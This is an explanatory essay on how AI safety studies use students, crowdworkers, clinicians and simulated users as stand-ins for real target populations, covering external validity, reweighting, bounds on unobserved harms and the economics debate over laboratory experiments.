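# Simulated users, crowdworkers and students as stand-ins for real people in AI safety studies

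## Who takes part in AI safety studies, and whom they stand for

AI safety research examines how artificial intelligence systems can harm people and how to prevent that harm. Much of this research needs people to talk to a system, score its answers or check its work, but these participants are seldom the people the conclusions are about. A company may test a public chatbot on paid online workers, and a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors would notice a diagnostic program's mistakes may have to rely on an experiment with undergraduates. In recent years, some researchers have replaced human participants with a second AI program. Such a substitute, whether a person or a program, is a stand-in, and the people a study's conclusions are meant to cover are its target population.

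AI safety studies commonly use stand-ins. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how much people rely on AI advice, found lay users or crowdworkers in 20 of 22 studies. Crowdworkers earn a fee per task through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

### One question in four versions

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes a reply by making these predictions one after another, and the same message can get a different reply on a second try. A study of whether a chatbot gives safe advice to people in distress therefore needs to find out how often the advice is unsafe, and for whom.

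Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took questions that real people had posted on a public counselling site and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from a language model. They had 150 Prolific members rate the answers for clarity, support and respect. These ratings show whether the advice reads well to somebody who did not ask for it. Twenty-three licensed therapists rated answers in the same way and also judged whether each was professionally acceptable. Neither group could have caught a dangerous reply, because the researchers had already checked that none of the answers was harmful.

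Students can also take part in studies that are closer to real use. In *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026) gave students at a Swiss university a support app for two or four weeks and logged how they used it. The students had troubles of their own, and the researchers found them through the university's counselling office. The researchers were studying how such a chatbot serves students whom a counsellor considers well enough to try it.

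*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated teenagers, so nobody in the conversations is in distress. Clinicians wrote cases of troubled teenagers, and a language model played each one in short, casual messages while the chatbot under test replied. Another model scored the transcript against 22 safety criteria. Clinicians, but no adolescents, judged a sample of the conversations for realism. This design can show whether a chatbot keeps to clinicians' rules when a program writes what clinicians expect a teenager to write.

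*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) comes closer to sampling the target population, at least for adults. It surveyed people in the United States who had recently had suicidal thoughts or another serious mental-health concern, and who had turned to a chatbot for support within the past year. The participants were recruited on Prolific, so the label "crowdworker" doesn't settle whether someone is a stand-in. A Prolific member who has confided in a chatbot during a crisis belongs to the target population, but the same person is a stand-in when rating a stranger's exchange.

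### The kinds of stand-in

Students are the traditional participants in university research because they are close at hand. Crowdworkers are nearly as easy to reach and more varied in age and occupation. Researchers hire qualified contractors for a credential or skill. Mock and colleagues, for instance, required a clinical licence and experience treating adolescents, and gave shortlisted applicants a paid trial of the work. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPHERE*, a template for documenting evaluations, that "expert" on crowdwork platforms can refer to workers who have only passed a qualification test.

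The other stand-ins are silicon subjects, language models that answer a survey or experiment as a human participant would. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), a sceptical paper, describes the method: the prompt contains a description of the person or group, called the persona, then the stimulus, such as a short story, then the questionnaire. The persona can be as brief as "US American women over 40", or it can be very detailed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes "digital twins", for which researchers give the model one person's past survey answers and interview transcripts so that it predicts what that person would say.

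A simulated user also has a persona, but it has to keep up a conversation, writing the user's side and responding to each of the chatbot's replies. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, built ten simulated users with practising clinicians to test how chatbots handle suicide risk. Some disclose acute suicidal thoughts, some only hint at them, and some show no sign of risk. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes its simulated users as approximations of clinical presentations that were not calibrated against real patients. They represent a clinician's understanding of a condition, and represent patients only to the extent that this understanding is accurate.

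Finally, a language model can do the scoring. Belli and colleagues give a model the transcript and a scoring guide, and it labels the chatbot's conduct on each of five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot detected the risk and whether it asked about it directly. The method assumes that the model scores much as a human judge would. Many automated tests use both a simulated user and a model as rater, and the two substitutions have to be checked separately because a realistic simulated user is not evidence that the rater is competent.

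### The four roles

A stand-in can take the place of the user who talks to the system, the person whom the system affects, the rater who scores its output, or the overseer who must catch its errors. In the chatbot example, the distressed person is both the user and the person affected, which makes the distinction easy to miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital program that looks for bleeding in head scans, where different people have the two roles. The emergency doctor who reads the program's warnings is the user. The patient is the person affected and may never learn that the program exists. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is an overseer.

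Raters measure AI systems and help to train them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) likens raters in a test to measuring instruments, since nobody is studying what the system does to them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), their ratings also help to shape the system. Raters typically see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those picks, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. If the raters prefer warmth to a blunt question about suicide, the chatbot will tend to become warmer and less blunt with everyone who uses it.

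Researchers disagree about whether raters are research participants. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) argues that workers who label training data usually supplement the researchers' own labour, and that they supply information about the text in front of them, not about themselves. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) argues that there is a strong case for counting them as participants, for their own protection. The question also matters to readers of the finished study, because a team that thinks of its raters as labour has little reason to record who they are, and without that record readers can't tell whom the raters stand for.

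Gaube and colleagues define overseers as people who monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when the risk is high enough. To do this, overseers need enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to intervene.

The same person can be adequate in one role and poor in another, because the roles require different abilities. For example, a nineteen-year-old student who has had mild psychological troubles is a fair stand-in for young users with similar troubles, since she writes as they write and gives up when they would. She can also rate whether a reply feels kind, perhaps better than a professional could. But as an overseer, she may not know the indirect signs of suicidal intent well enough to notice when the chatbot misses one. A psychiatrist has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Ma and colleagues note that domain experts can give more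 reliable judgements than non-experts, but that their perceptions may not match those of the intended users. Some researchers deliberately choose non-experts as overseers, to imitate a future in which AI systems know more than the people who supervise them.

A simulated user can send the messages a desperate person might send, and that may be enough to expose a bad reply. But the reply cannot harm a simulated user, whereas it could worsen a real person's mood or keep them from calling a relative instead. A study with simulated users can therefore show what the chatbot did, but any claim about how this affects people needs other evidence.

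### Experiments, validity and effect size

Researchers usually measure a system's effects on people with a randomized experiment. Suppose they recruit 200 students and toss a coin to decide whether each one gets a support chatbot for a month or a leaflet with helpline numbers. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so if their moods differ afterwards, the difference is due to either the chatbot or luck. Internal validity is the degree to which a study justifies that inference. It is weaker if, say, half the leaflet group uses another chatbot without telling the researchers, or if the developer updates the model midway.

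External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for people, tasks, outcomes and settings outside the study. Randomly assigning participants to conditions does not improve it. Randomizing more carefully, or using 2,000 students, gives a better estimate of the effect on similar students but doesn't show what would happen to a fifty-year-old in a crisis.

An effect size states how large the difference is. Say the students fill in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, and that the chatbot group ends with an average of 9 points and the leaflet group with 11. (The numbers are invented.) The raw effect is 2 points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If that is 5 points, then

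d = (11 − 9) / 5 = 0.4.

The choice of participants can affect this figure without anyone noticing. If the researchers had excluded everyone with severe symptoms, the remaining scores might have been closer together, with a standard deviation of 4. The same 2-point improvement would then give d = 0.5, so the effect would look larger even though the chatbot had not helped anyone more. The raw difference can also mislead, because a student who starts at 3 points has almost no room to improve, while someone who starts at 22 has a great deal.

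Writing the finding out in full is a good way to avoid overstating it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template that covers the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its margin of uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and the scope beyond which the claim needs more evidence. For the invented trial, the finding would read, "Among students at one university, a month with the chatbot lowered depression scores by about 2 points compared with a leaflet. Any claim about older people or people in crisis needs further evidence."

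### Why researchers use stand-ins

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what kept them from studying people. Lack of time ranked highest, followed by funding and access to participants. One interviewee dropped a planned $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another estimated that purely computational work costs under $1,000 a paper. Some participants are also much harder to recruit than others. Wang and colleagues recruited their 150 crowdworkers within a month, paying each $10 for 15 minutes, or $1,500 in total. They had to recruit the therapists through mailing lists and personal referrals, because public platforms have no reliable way to verify a licence, and found 23 in about two months.

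Silicon subjects are even cheaper, and they do not tire of long questionnaires. Hullman and colleagues report that some scholars hope to use them for groups that are hard to recruit, such as elites and small minorities. But the harder a group is to recruit, the fewer human answers there are to check the simulation against.

Vaccaro and colleagues observe that leading models advance from week to week, while a large study with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse. By the time the results are in, the public may be using a different model. A product also has no users before its release, which is when a developer would most like to know whether it is safe. Belli and colleagues give both reasons for automating their test.

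Researchers can also replay a conversation with a simulated user from the same point, which they can't do with a real person. When a chatbot in Mock and colleagues' design refuses a request, the software copies the conversation and continues each copy differently. The simulated teenager accepts the refusal in one copy, rephrases the request in another, and applies emotional pressure in a third. The copies are identical up to that point, so any later difference comes from the teenager's response or from the randomness of the models. Repeated runs don't add variety among the users, however. Belli and colleagues run each persona five times because the models' replies vary, but all five runs represent the same imagined person.

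The remaining reason is ethical. Researchers should not test an unproven chatbot on suicidal people, and they take care not to. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a Prolific study of a mental-health chatbot, screened out people who had suicidal or homicidal thoughts or great difficulty coping with severe symptoms. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), whose users were 18 to 23 years old, excluded anyone whose questionnaire scores indicated severe distress. In Pinna and colleagues' study, counsellors did not offer the app to students they thought were at high risk, and the researchers then excluded anyone who scored above 20 on the PHQ-9 or reported any thoughts of self-harm. Studies of misuse face a similar problem. A study of whether AI helps people build weapons cannot let participants build one, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend harmless substitute tasks.

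Each of these exclusions is justified, but together they leave out of human studies the people whose safety is the most urgent question. Simulated users are one way to try to fill this gap. Another is to survey people about what has already happened to them, as *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* does. This exposes nobody to a new system, but it can cover only chatbots already in use and people who are still able to answer.

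## Deciding what a result must show about people outside the study

Whether a stand-in is good enough depends on what the study has to establish, so before recruiting anyone, researchers should write down the target population, the role the stand-in will fill, and the kind of claim they want to make. For the support chatbot, they might write that the population is adults in the United States who open the chatbot while in distress, that the stand-ins will act as users, and that the claim is that fewer than one in 10,000 of these adults receives advice that endangers them. A sample of 200 students with mild troubles clearly can't support that claim, but this would be harder to see if the researchers had written only that "the chatbot is safe for people in distress."

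Researchers also need to specify when the people they want to learn about will be using the AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run human uplift studies, which are experiments, nearly always randomized, on how access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. One interviewee complained that readers confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they would use it a few years after a launch, with practice. People recruited today are only stand-ins for those more practised future users, though they can represent today's users.

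### Five kinds of claim

Showing that a failure can happen requires the least from a sample. If a student pretending to be desperate gets the chatbot to agree that his family would be better off without him, the failure is possible, even if the student was calm and 499 others tried and failed. The researcher only has to argue that a real user could send the same messages. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence that none can happen. One of the interviewees made this point about misuse, saying that if AI gives no advantage on the one route to a weapon that a study covers, it may still give an advantage on routes that nobody studied.

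To make a claim about direction, such as that the chatbot lowers distress on average, researchers need a more varied sample, but it doesn't have to match the target population's proportions. They can deliberately recruit groups they expect to respond very differently, such as students who use chatbots daily and pensioners who never have. If the chatbot helps in every group, and its average effect in the target population lies between the smallest and largest group effects, then it also helps the target population on average. Researchers have to assume the second condition, because the study's own data can't confirm it.

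A partial conjunction test is less strict than requiring a clear result in every group. Suppose four groups give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01 and 0.2. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the chatbot had no effect.) To test whether the chatbot helps in at least three of the groups, the researcher takes the third-smallest value and multiplies it by the number of values from that rank upwards, which is two. The result, 0.02, is fairly good evidence that the chatbot helps in at least three of the four groups, but it is of little use if most real users resemble the group with the p-value of 0.2.

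A study can correctly find that system A is safer than system B even if its sample has some flaws. Crowdworkers may write tamer messages than people in crisis, but if this makes both systems look too safe by a similar amount, A still ranks as safer. The ranking may be wrong if the two systems fail with different kinds of user.

A claim about the size of an effect needs either the right mix of people or enough information to correct for the wrong mix. Somebody deciding whether a chatbot is worth its cost needs to know the size of the benefit, because knowing only that the chatbot helps doesn't distinguish a benefit of half a point from one of six points. A claim about how often a harm occurs needs a large sample in which vulnerable people have a known chance of being included, and they have to use the system as they ordinarily would. A tester who provokes 40 dangerous replies in an afternoon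 has shown that such replies are possible, but not how many users will get one.

### How a study can differ from its target

Political scientists who work on research methods sort the differences between a study and its target into people, treatment, outcome and setting. A study can match its target on some of these and differ greatly from it on others.

A study's participants can differ from the people it is meant to describe. One interviewee's study used law students instead of lawyers because lawyers' time cost too much. Paskov and colleagues add that researchers cannot recruit malicious attackers, and that the students and professionals who play them have different motives and incentives. In AI studies, the treatment can also change without warning. Another interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a public model refused more requests after an update, and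 the team could no longer get the earlier version. The outcome differs when a trial measures mood after a month but the decision depends on hospital admissions over a year. The setting differs when participants try a chatbot in a quiet laboratory in the afternoon but real users open it alone at three in the morning.

Researchers can sometimes adjust a result after the study to account for differences between the participants and the people outside it. Adjustment can do little if the study tested the wrong treatment or measured the wrong outcome, so researchers have to get those right in the design. They can adjust for setting only if it varied within the study. If some students used the chatbot during exams and others during the holidays, researchers can estimate how exam stress changes the effect and adjust for it, but they can't do this if everyone used it during exams.

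### How much effects vary between populations

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, tried to measure how far results in psychology and economics depend on who takes part, how researchers design the study and how they analyse the data. Their measure is the heterogeneity factor,

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²),

where σ is the ordinary sampling error of a study and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across populations, designs or analyses. If the true effect is the same everywhere, H is 1. If H is 2, a study's margin of error has to double before it covers the variation.

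The estimates for populations came from projects in which many laboratories ran the same experiment on their own participants. The median H across 70 such meta-analyses was 1.08, and only four exceeded 2. For designs, the median was 3.36 across 11 meta-analyses. One source was *Competition and moral behavior*, which randomly allocated participants to 45 experimental designs testing the same hypothesis, so that the design changed while the population stayed the same. For analyses, the median was 4.08, across only five cases in which different analysts tested one hypothesis on the same data.

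Such comparisons of H can mislead because larger samples have a smaller σ, so they produce a larger H from the same real variation. The absolute figures avoid this problem and show the same pattern. Among the meta-analyses that used the standardized effect d, the median τ was 0.06 across populations and 0.23 across designs.

The population figure may still be too low for other uses. Holzmeister and colleagues acknowledge that most of the samples were university students in Western countries, and that many of the experiments found no effect, which left little that could vary between populations. Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, object that any such estimate depends on who was sampled. They and a colleague put H between 1.7 and 9.6 in data from a study designed to include more varied samples. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues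 (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, answered that the highest values came from comparisons of only two samples, which is too few to estimate H. Across the study's 11 samples, 10 of them from online platforms, they found values from 1.0 to about 3. When they dropped participants who had failed an attention check, the range shrank to between 1.0 and 1.7. Dropping over a third of the participants increases σ, which by itself lowers H, but it would lower a value of 3.0 only to about 2.5. Much of the apparent difference between populations was therefore probably a difference in how many people were paying attention.

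This is a good reason to choose the task and the outcome measure as carefully as the participants. It is less reassuring about the participants themselves. Students in different Western cities may respond alike to a psychology experiment but still respond differently from pensioners to a chatbot, because the students have used chatbots before. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably gain little from AI on a task, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

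### Reweighting a sample

A trait that changes the size of an effect, as experience with AI seems to, is an effect modifier. If researchers have measured it, they can estimate the effect in each group separately and then combine the groups in the proportions of the target population:

target effect = Σ (effect in group g × group g's share of the target population).

In an invented example, a support chatbot improves wellbeing by 2 points among people who often use AI and by 8 points among people who rarely do. A trial in an online sample with 80% frequent users would find an average effect of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 points. In a target population with 30% frequent users, the average effect would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 points. The trial would underestimate the effect in the target population by almost half, even if it were run correctly.

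The same arithmetic can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A gives unsafe advice to 2% of frequent users and 10% of infrequent users, while system B gives it to 4% and 6%. A then has the lower overall rate in the online sample (3.6% against 4.4%) but the higher rate in the target population (7.6% against 5.4%).

Reweighting works only if every group in the target population appears in the sample and the researcher knows each group's share of that population. Within each group, the people who joined the study must also respond, on average, like those who did not. This fails if, for instance, the infrequent users who sign up for online studies are unusually comfortable with computers. The treatment, outcome and setting must also match the target, because reweighting adjusts only for the mix of people in the sample.

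If the sample contains no infrequent users, the target effect is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × x, and the study provides no information about x, the effect among infrequent users. If x could be anywhere between −2 and 10, the target effect could be anywhere between −0.8 and 7.6. Recruiting additional frequent users would not narrow that range.

An unmeasured modifier is harder to notice. Suppose the researchers recorded age but not AI use, and 80% of participants in every age group were frequent users. The effect would then be 3.2 points in every age group, so reweighting by age would return 3.2 whatever the target population's age distribution. The researchers could truthfully report that they had adjusted the sample to match the population, but their estimate would still be 3 points too low.

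Even when the assumptions hold, reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In a trial of 200 people, the 40 infrequent users would account for 70% of the weighted average. If half of each group gets the chatbot and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 5, the 95% margin of error rises from about 1.4 points for the sample's own average to about 2.2 for the reweighted one. With many traits, the groups become too small to estimate separately, so researchers use statistical models of who joins the study, how the outcome depends on the traits, or both. These models still can't account for a modifier that nobody measured, because that requires data from the people concerned.

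### Harms that nobody in the study suffered

Suppose 1,000 people try the chatbot and none comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the probability of seeing no cases among n independent participants is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%, or roughly 3/n, which here is 3 in 1,000. This rule works for samples above about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications.

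If a study finds no cases among 1,000 participants, the upper limit on the rate is 0.3%. Among 100 million users, that is up to 300,000 people, and the study cannot show whether the true number is that high or zero. Researchers would need 300,000 participants with no cases to lower the limit to one in 100,000. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, which gives a limit of 2.7% if there are no cases. Only three had more than 1,000.

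Even these limits assume that participants are a random sample of users and that the researchers would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. A questionnaire at the end of a one-hour session would miss someone whose condition worsened a week later.

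The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If 50 of the 1,000 participants had suicidal thoughts, the limit for people like them is 3/50, or 6%. If the researchers excluded everyone with suicidal thoughts, as trials of support chatbots often do, they can't set a limit for that group from the study. They also can't set one by repeatedly running the same few personas.

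### What trial reports should say about participants

Readers can make these checks only if a study describes its participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says most uplift studies will probably use motivated college students who already know AI systems, and recommends recording as much about each participant as ethics rules allow.

Several of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cover the target population and how the sample compares with it. Authors should define the target population separately from the sample, by expertise in the subject and by AI literacy (skill in using AI), and explain why they chose it. They should report how the people they recruited compare with that population, both overall and in each arm of the trial. The title of their paper should name the population,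 for example "novice programmers".

The guidelines also call for the entry criteria, the setting, and definitions of "screened", "enrolled", "completed" and "analysed" as used in the study. Authors should report how many people they excluded and why, and repeat the analysis with those people included. That second analysis can change the conclusion, given what happened to H when Holzmeister and colleagues removed inattentive participants.

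Researchers should measure AI literacy and subject expertise before assigning participants to conditions, because using the system may change the answers. They should also name in advance the subgroups they intend to compare. Detecting a difference in effect between subgroups takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting the main effect, so many trials will be too small, and under the guidelines, authors should say so. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies. But the participant items take little work compared with running a trial, and researchers can't later reweight the results by AI literacy or expertise if they didn't measure them.

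## What economists learned from comparing students with other people

Economists have argued for decades about whether students can stand in for other people, and some have tested this by giving the same tasks to students, crowdworkers, executives and the general public. In a typical economics experiment, undergraduates sit at computers, read a set of rules and make choices that decide how much money they take home. The comparisons did not involve AI, but they measured how much the results change when other people do the task, which a researcher who tests a chatbot on students has to guess.

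### Scrutiny, stakes and context

Much of the argument is about the gift exchange game. A buyer offers a price, and a seller then chooses the quality of the goods. Better quality costs the seller money and the rules don't require it, so a purely selfish seller would deliver the worst quality at any price. In the laboratory, sellers usually give better quality to buyers who offer more. Economists have cited such results as evidence that fairness matters in real markets.

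Levitt and List (2007) questioned that step in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* One of their main examples was List's series of experiments with sports card dealers. In a laboratory, the dealers rewarded generous buyers, much as students do, both in the standard game and when selling real baseball cards. List then sent hired buyers to dealers' stands at a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were being studied. There, paying more hardly improved the quality of the card unless the buyer could have it graded and might come back, which gave the dealer a reputation to protect. The sellers were dealers in both settings, so the use of students can't explain the difference.

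Levitt and List explain it with a simple model, in which a person's satisfaction U has a moral part M and a financial part W:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

Here, a is the chosen action, v the money at stake, n the strength of the social norm and s the degree of scrutiny. When a researcher watches people divide a few dollars, scrutiny is high and stakes are low, so the moral part should count for more than it would in an anonymous market. Under this model, people should therefore look kinder in the laboratory than they are when they trade with strangers.

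The evidence on scrutiny and stakes is mixed. In the dictator game, a participant splits a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. In one version, 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3 out of $10, but only 12 of 77 did so when the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that other experiments cast doubt on this result. In a second study, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%. In a third, offers barely differed between $10 and $40.

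Participants also bring expectations that the researcher doesn't control. Levitt and List describe work by Henrich and colleagues, who had members of 15 small-scale communities play almost identical games. The Orma recognised that one game resembled the harambee, their custom of contributing to a new road or school, and gave generously. The Hadza of Tanzania made low offers and often rejected those they received. Students from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies have customs of their own, and researchers who test only these students can't separate those customs from general human behaviour. Similarly, a student who knows chatbots as homework helpers may bring different expectations to a support chatbot than a pensioner who has used them only on a bank's website.

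The length of a study also matters. In a field experiment on wages, workers who received an unexpectedly generous wage worked harder than other workers for the first few hours, but no harder after that. An hour-long session with a new chatbot may likewise capture a reaction that would fade within a day.

Being watched may make people more careful in a study of AI oversight, just as it may make them kinder in an economics experiment. A student who knows that researchers are counting missed errors has a reason to check every output, while a doctor at the end of a long shift may be less thorough. If so, the experiment would overstate how often people catch errors. The card dealers' behavior makes this plausible, but researchers can't use it to estimate the size of the overstatement.

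### Whether the size of an effect has to carry over

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, replied that the critics had misplaced the problem. They write an outcome Y as a function of all its causes,

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ),

and define the effect of X₁ as the change in Y when X₁ changes and everything else stays fixed. Among the things that stay fixed are the participants' traits, the rules and the amount at stake. A laboratory experiment gives the effect of X₁ at one set of these values, and a card show gives it at another. Somebody who wants to know the effect in a third place, such as a hospital, has no general reason to prefer either one.

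The size of an effect is the same everywhere only if the other causes simply add to the outcome, so that Y = φ(X₁) + g(X₂, …, Xₙ), and φ is a straight line. Here Y is the outcome and X₁ is the cause being studied. Suppose that older people have lower wellbeing than younger people but gain exactly as much from a support chatbot. Age then belongs in g, and a trial with only twenty-year-olds gives the right effect for people of all ages. But if experience with AI changes how much people gain, it is an effect modifier, and the trial gives the effect only for people as experienced as its participants.

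A student sample is therefore misleading about an effect when an effect modifier varies too little in it, but other differences from the public don't matter. Reweighting can work in principle with only a few inexperienced students, but the estimate may be too imprecise to be useful. If 10 of 200 students have hardly used AI, five of those 10 get the chatbot, and scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin of error for the effect among the 10 is more than 6 points in either direction. With 100 inexperienced students, it would be about 2 points.

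Falk and Heckman also respond to the complaints about stakes and participants with experimental results. Sellers and workers in gift exchange experiments still repaid generosity when the sums equalled three months' income, and non-students behaved much like students in the game. They suggest using the laboratory to vary factors that might matter, such as scrutiny. An AI researcher can do this easily, for instance by telling only half the participants that somebody will review their transcripts.

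For many purposes, the size of an effect doesn't have to carry over. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most laboratory studies are meant to establish only the direction of an effect. This requires only that the differences between the laboratory and the outside world don't reverse the direction in which Y moves as X₁ increases. They point out that Levitt and List thought the direction of laboratory findings would probably hold elsewhere even where the size did not. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, confirm this reading, so the two camps disagreed less than the tone of the debate suggests.

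Economists disagreed about whether every experiment needs external validity. Replying to Levitt and List, the experimental economist Colin Camerer argued that external validity is essential for studies meant to guide policy but irrelevant for studies of general principles. Kessler and Vesterlund object that a general principle has to apply somewhere besides the laboratory, which seems right. Camerer's exemption would cover few AI safety studies anyway, because somebody usually wants to use the result to decide whether a system is fit for particular people.

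Al-Ubaydli and List raise another problem that random assignment can't remove. Everyone in an ordinary experiment has agreed to take part, so the experiment estimates the effect among people who agree. They give the example of parents who enrol their children in a preschool programme because they expect it to help. If those parents are right about their own children, the effect is larger among enrolled children than it would be among the rest. People who volunteer to use a support chatbot for a month may also be those with the most to gain from it.

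Economists can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people who don't know they are in an experiment, as technology companies do when they show two versions of a product to different customers. An AI company could compare two versions of a chatbot this way among its actual users. This is hard to defend when one version might endanger somebody in a crisis, because that person would have had no chance to refuse.

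List later defended laboratory experiments, whose share in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, has more than halved since 2000. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) argues that this decline is a loss because laboratory and field experiments estimate different quantities. Field experiments do have an advantage for claims about particular people. Tan, Zhao and Zizzo (2023), in *Scientific Inference from Field and Laboratory Economic Experiments*, checked 520 economics papers and found that participants and tasks in field experiments were more likely to match the papers' main claims, especially in tests of policy. An earlier paper, *Field Experiments*, makes the stronger argument that for many laboratory games a realistic environment matters more than a representative sample. The evidence on card dealers fits that view, as does Holzmeister and colleagues' finding that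 results vary more between designs than between populations.

### The same survey in three populations

*Testing the Waters* (Snowberg and Yariv, 2018) reports the most thorough direct comparison. Snowberg and Yariv gave a survey with real money at stake to the undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology, and 819 of the 899 completed it. Because nearly everyone took part, the results describe the whole student body, not just those who like experiments. Snowberg and Yariv also gave the survey to 995 MTurk workers and to 1,001 people from a commercial panel who matched the US population in age, income and gender. The survey took about 35 minutes and covered generosity, risk, honesty, competition, reasoning and several other traits.

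The averages differed a great deal:

| Measure | Caltech students | MTurk workers | US sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 14 | 26 | 39 |
| Tokens put into a risky project, out of 200 | 143 | 98 | 95 |
| Chose the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma | 68% | 57% | 46% |
| Correct answers to three questions with a tempting wrong answer | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| Chose to be paid by competition | 33% | 29% | 40% |

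On most measures, the students were at one extreme and the US sample at the other. Snowberg and Yariv conclude that students can provide a bound on other people's behaviour. If students give away 14 tokens on average, other groups probably give at least that many. On the competition measure, however, the students came between the other two groups. A correct bound can also be too loose to be much use, since knowing that a group gives at least 14 tokens would not lead anyone to expect 39.

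Other researchers have found the same pattern. Belot and colleagues, whose results Snowberg and Yariv summarise, compared how students and non-students from an Oxford laboratory's participant pool played five games. The non-students cared more about other players' outcomes and reasoned less strategically.

Demographic differences don't explain the gap. In Snowberg and Yariv's *Online Appendix for “Testing the Waters”*, reweighting the Caltech students by gender or by race changed most averages only slightly. Practice explains some of it. The Caltech students had taken versions of the survey before, and in the first round, in 2013, they were about as generous as the MTurk workers were later. As they repeated the task, they became less generous and scored higher on the reasoning questions. People who take part in AI studies every week may change in similar ways, so it is worth asking participants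 how many studies they have done.

To use students as a bound in an AI study, a researcher has to know whether their results would be higher or lower than the public's. For example, a study might measure how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Students who resist tempting wrong answers in a survey might also resist the chatbot's, which would make their error rate a lower bound for the public's. But students who use chatbots every day might trust them more, which would raise their error rate. Because these two influences work in opposite directions, researchers can't treat the students' rate as a bound until someone has measured both groups.

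Relationships between traits were more similar across the samples than the averages were. Snowberg and Yariv examined 55 correlations, such as whether people who take more risks also give less away, and recorded whether each was positive, negative or too weak to distinguish from zero. The result was the same in all three samples for 23 of them. Only four were clearly positive in one sample and clearly negative in another. The other 28 were clear in only one or two samples, and never in opposite directions.

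A second calculation in the appendix makes this result less encouraging. Snowberg and Yariv repeatedly divided a larger pool of MTurk workers into three groups at random and compared the same 55 correlations. On average, the random groups agreed fully on 37 correlations and contradicted each other on 0.3. The real populations therefore disagreed more than would be expected from chance alone. Noisier answers can explain why some correlations disappeared in the US sample, but not easily why four reversed.

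Whether the averages or the relationships matter depends on the decision. In an interview for the American Economic Association's article *Beyond the lab* (2021), Snowberg used the example of how people value future money. A dollar arriving a month later was worth about 77 cents to the students and 67 cents to both other groups. The student results are enough for a policy that only requires people to prefer money sooner, but not for one that depends on how much they discount later money. By the same reasoning, a student trial might show that a warning label makes people check a chatbot's answers more often, but not how many errors a hospital's staff would still miss.

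### More varied samples and noisier answers

Snowberg and Yariv also measured how consistently people answered. They included several questions in two versions that should produce the same answer apart from random error. The share of the variation that comes from error is then

error share = 1 − correlation between the two answers.

The share for generosity was 15% among the students, 18% on MTurk and 37% in the US sample. For investment in risky projects, the shares were 43%, 47% and 59%, respectively. The students had the smallest error on nearly every measure. The exception was a test of implicit racial attitudes.

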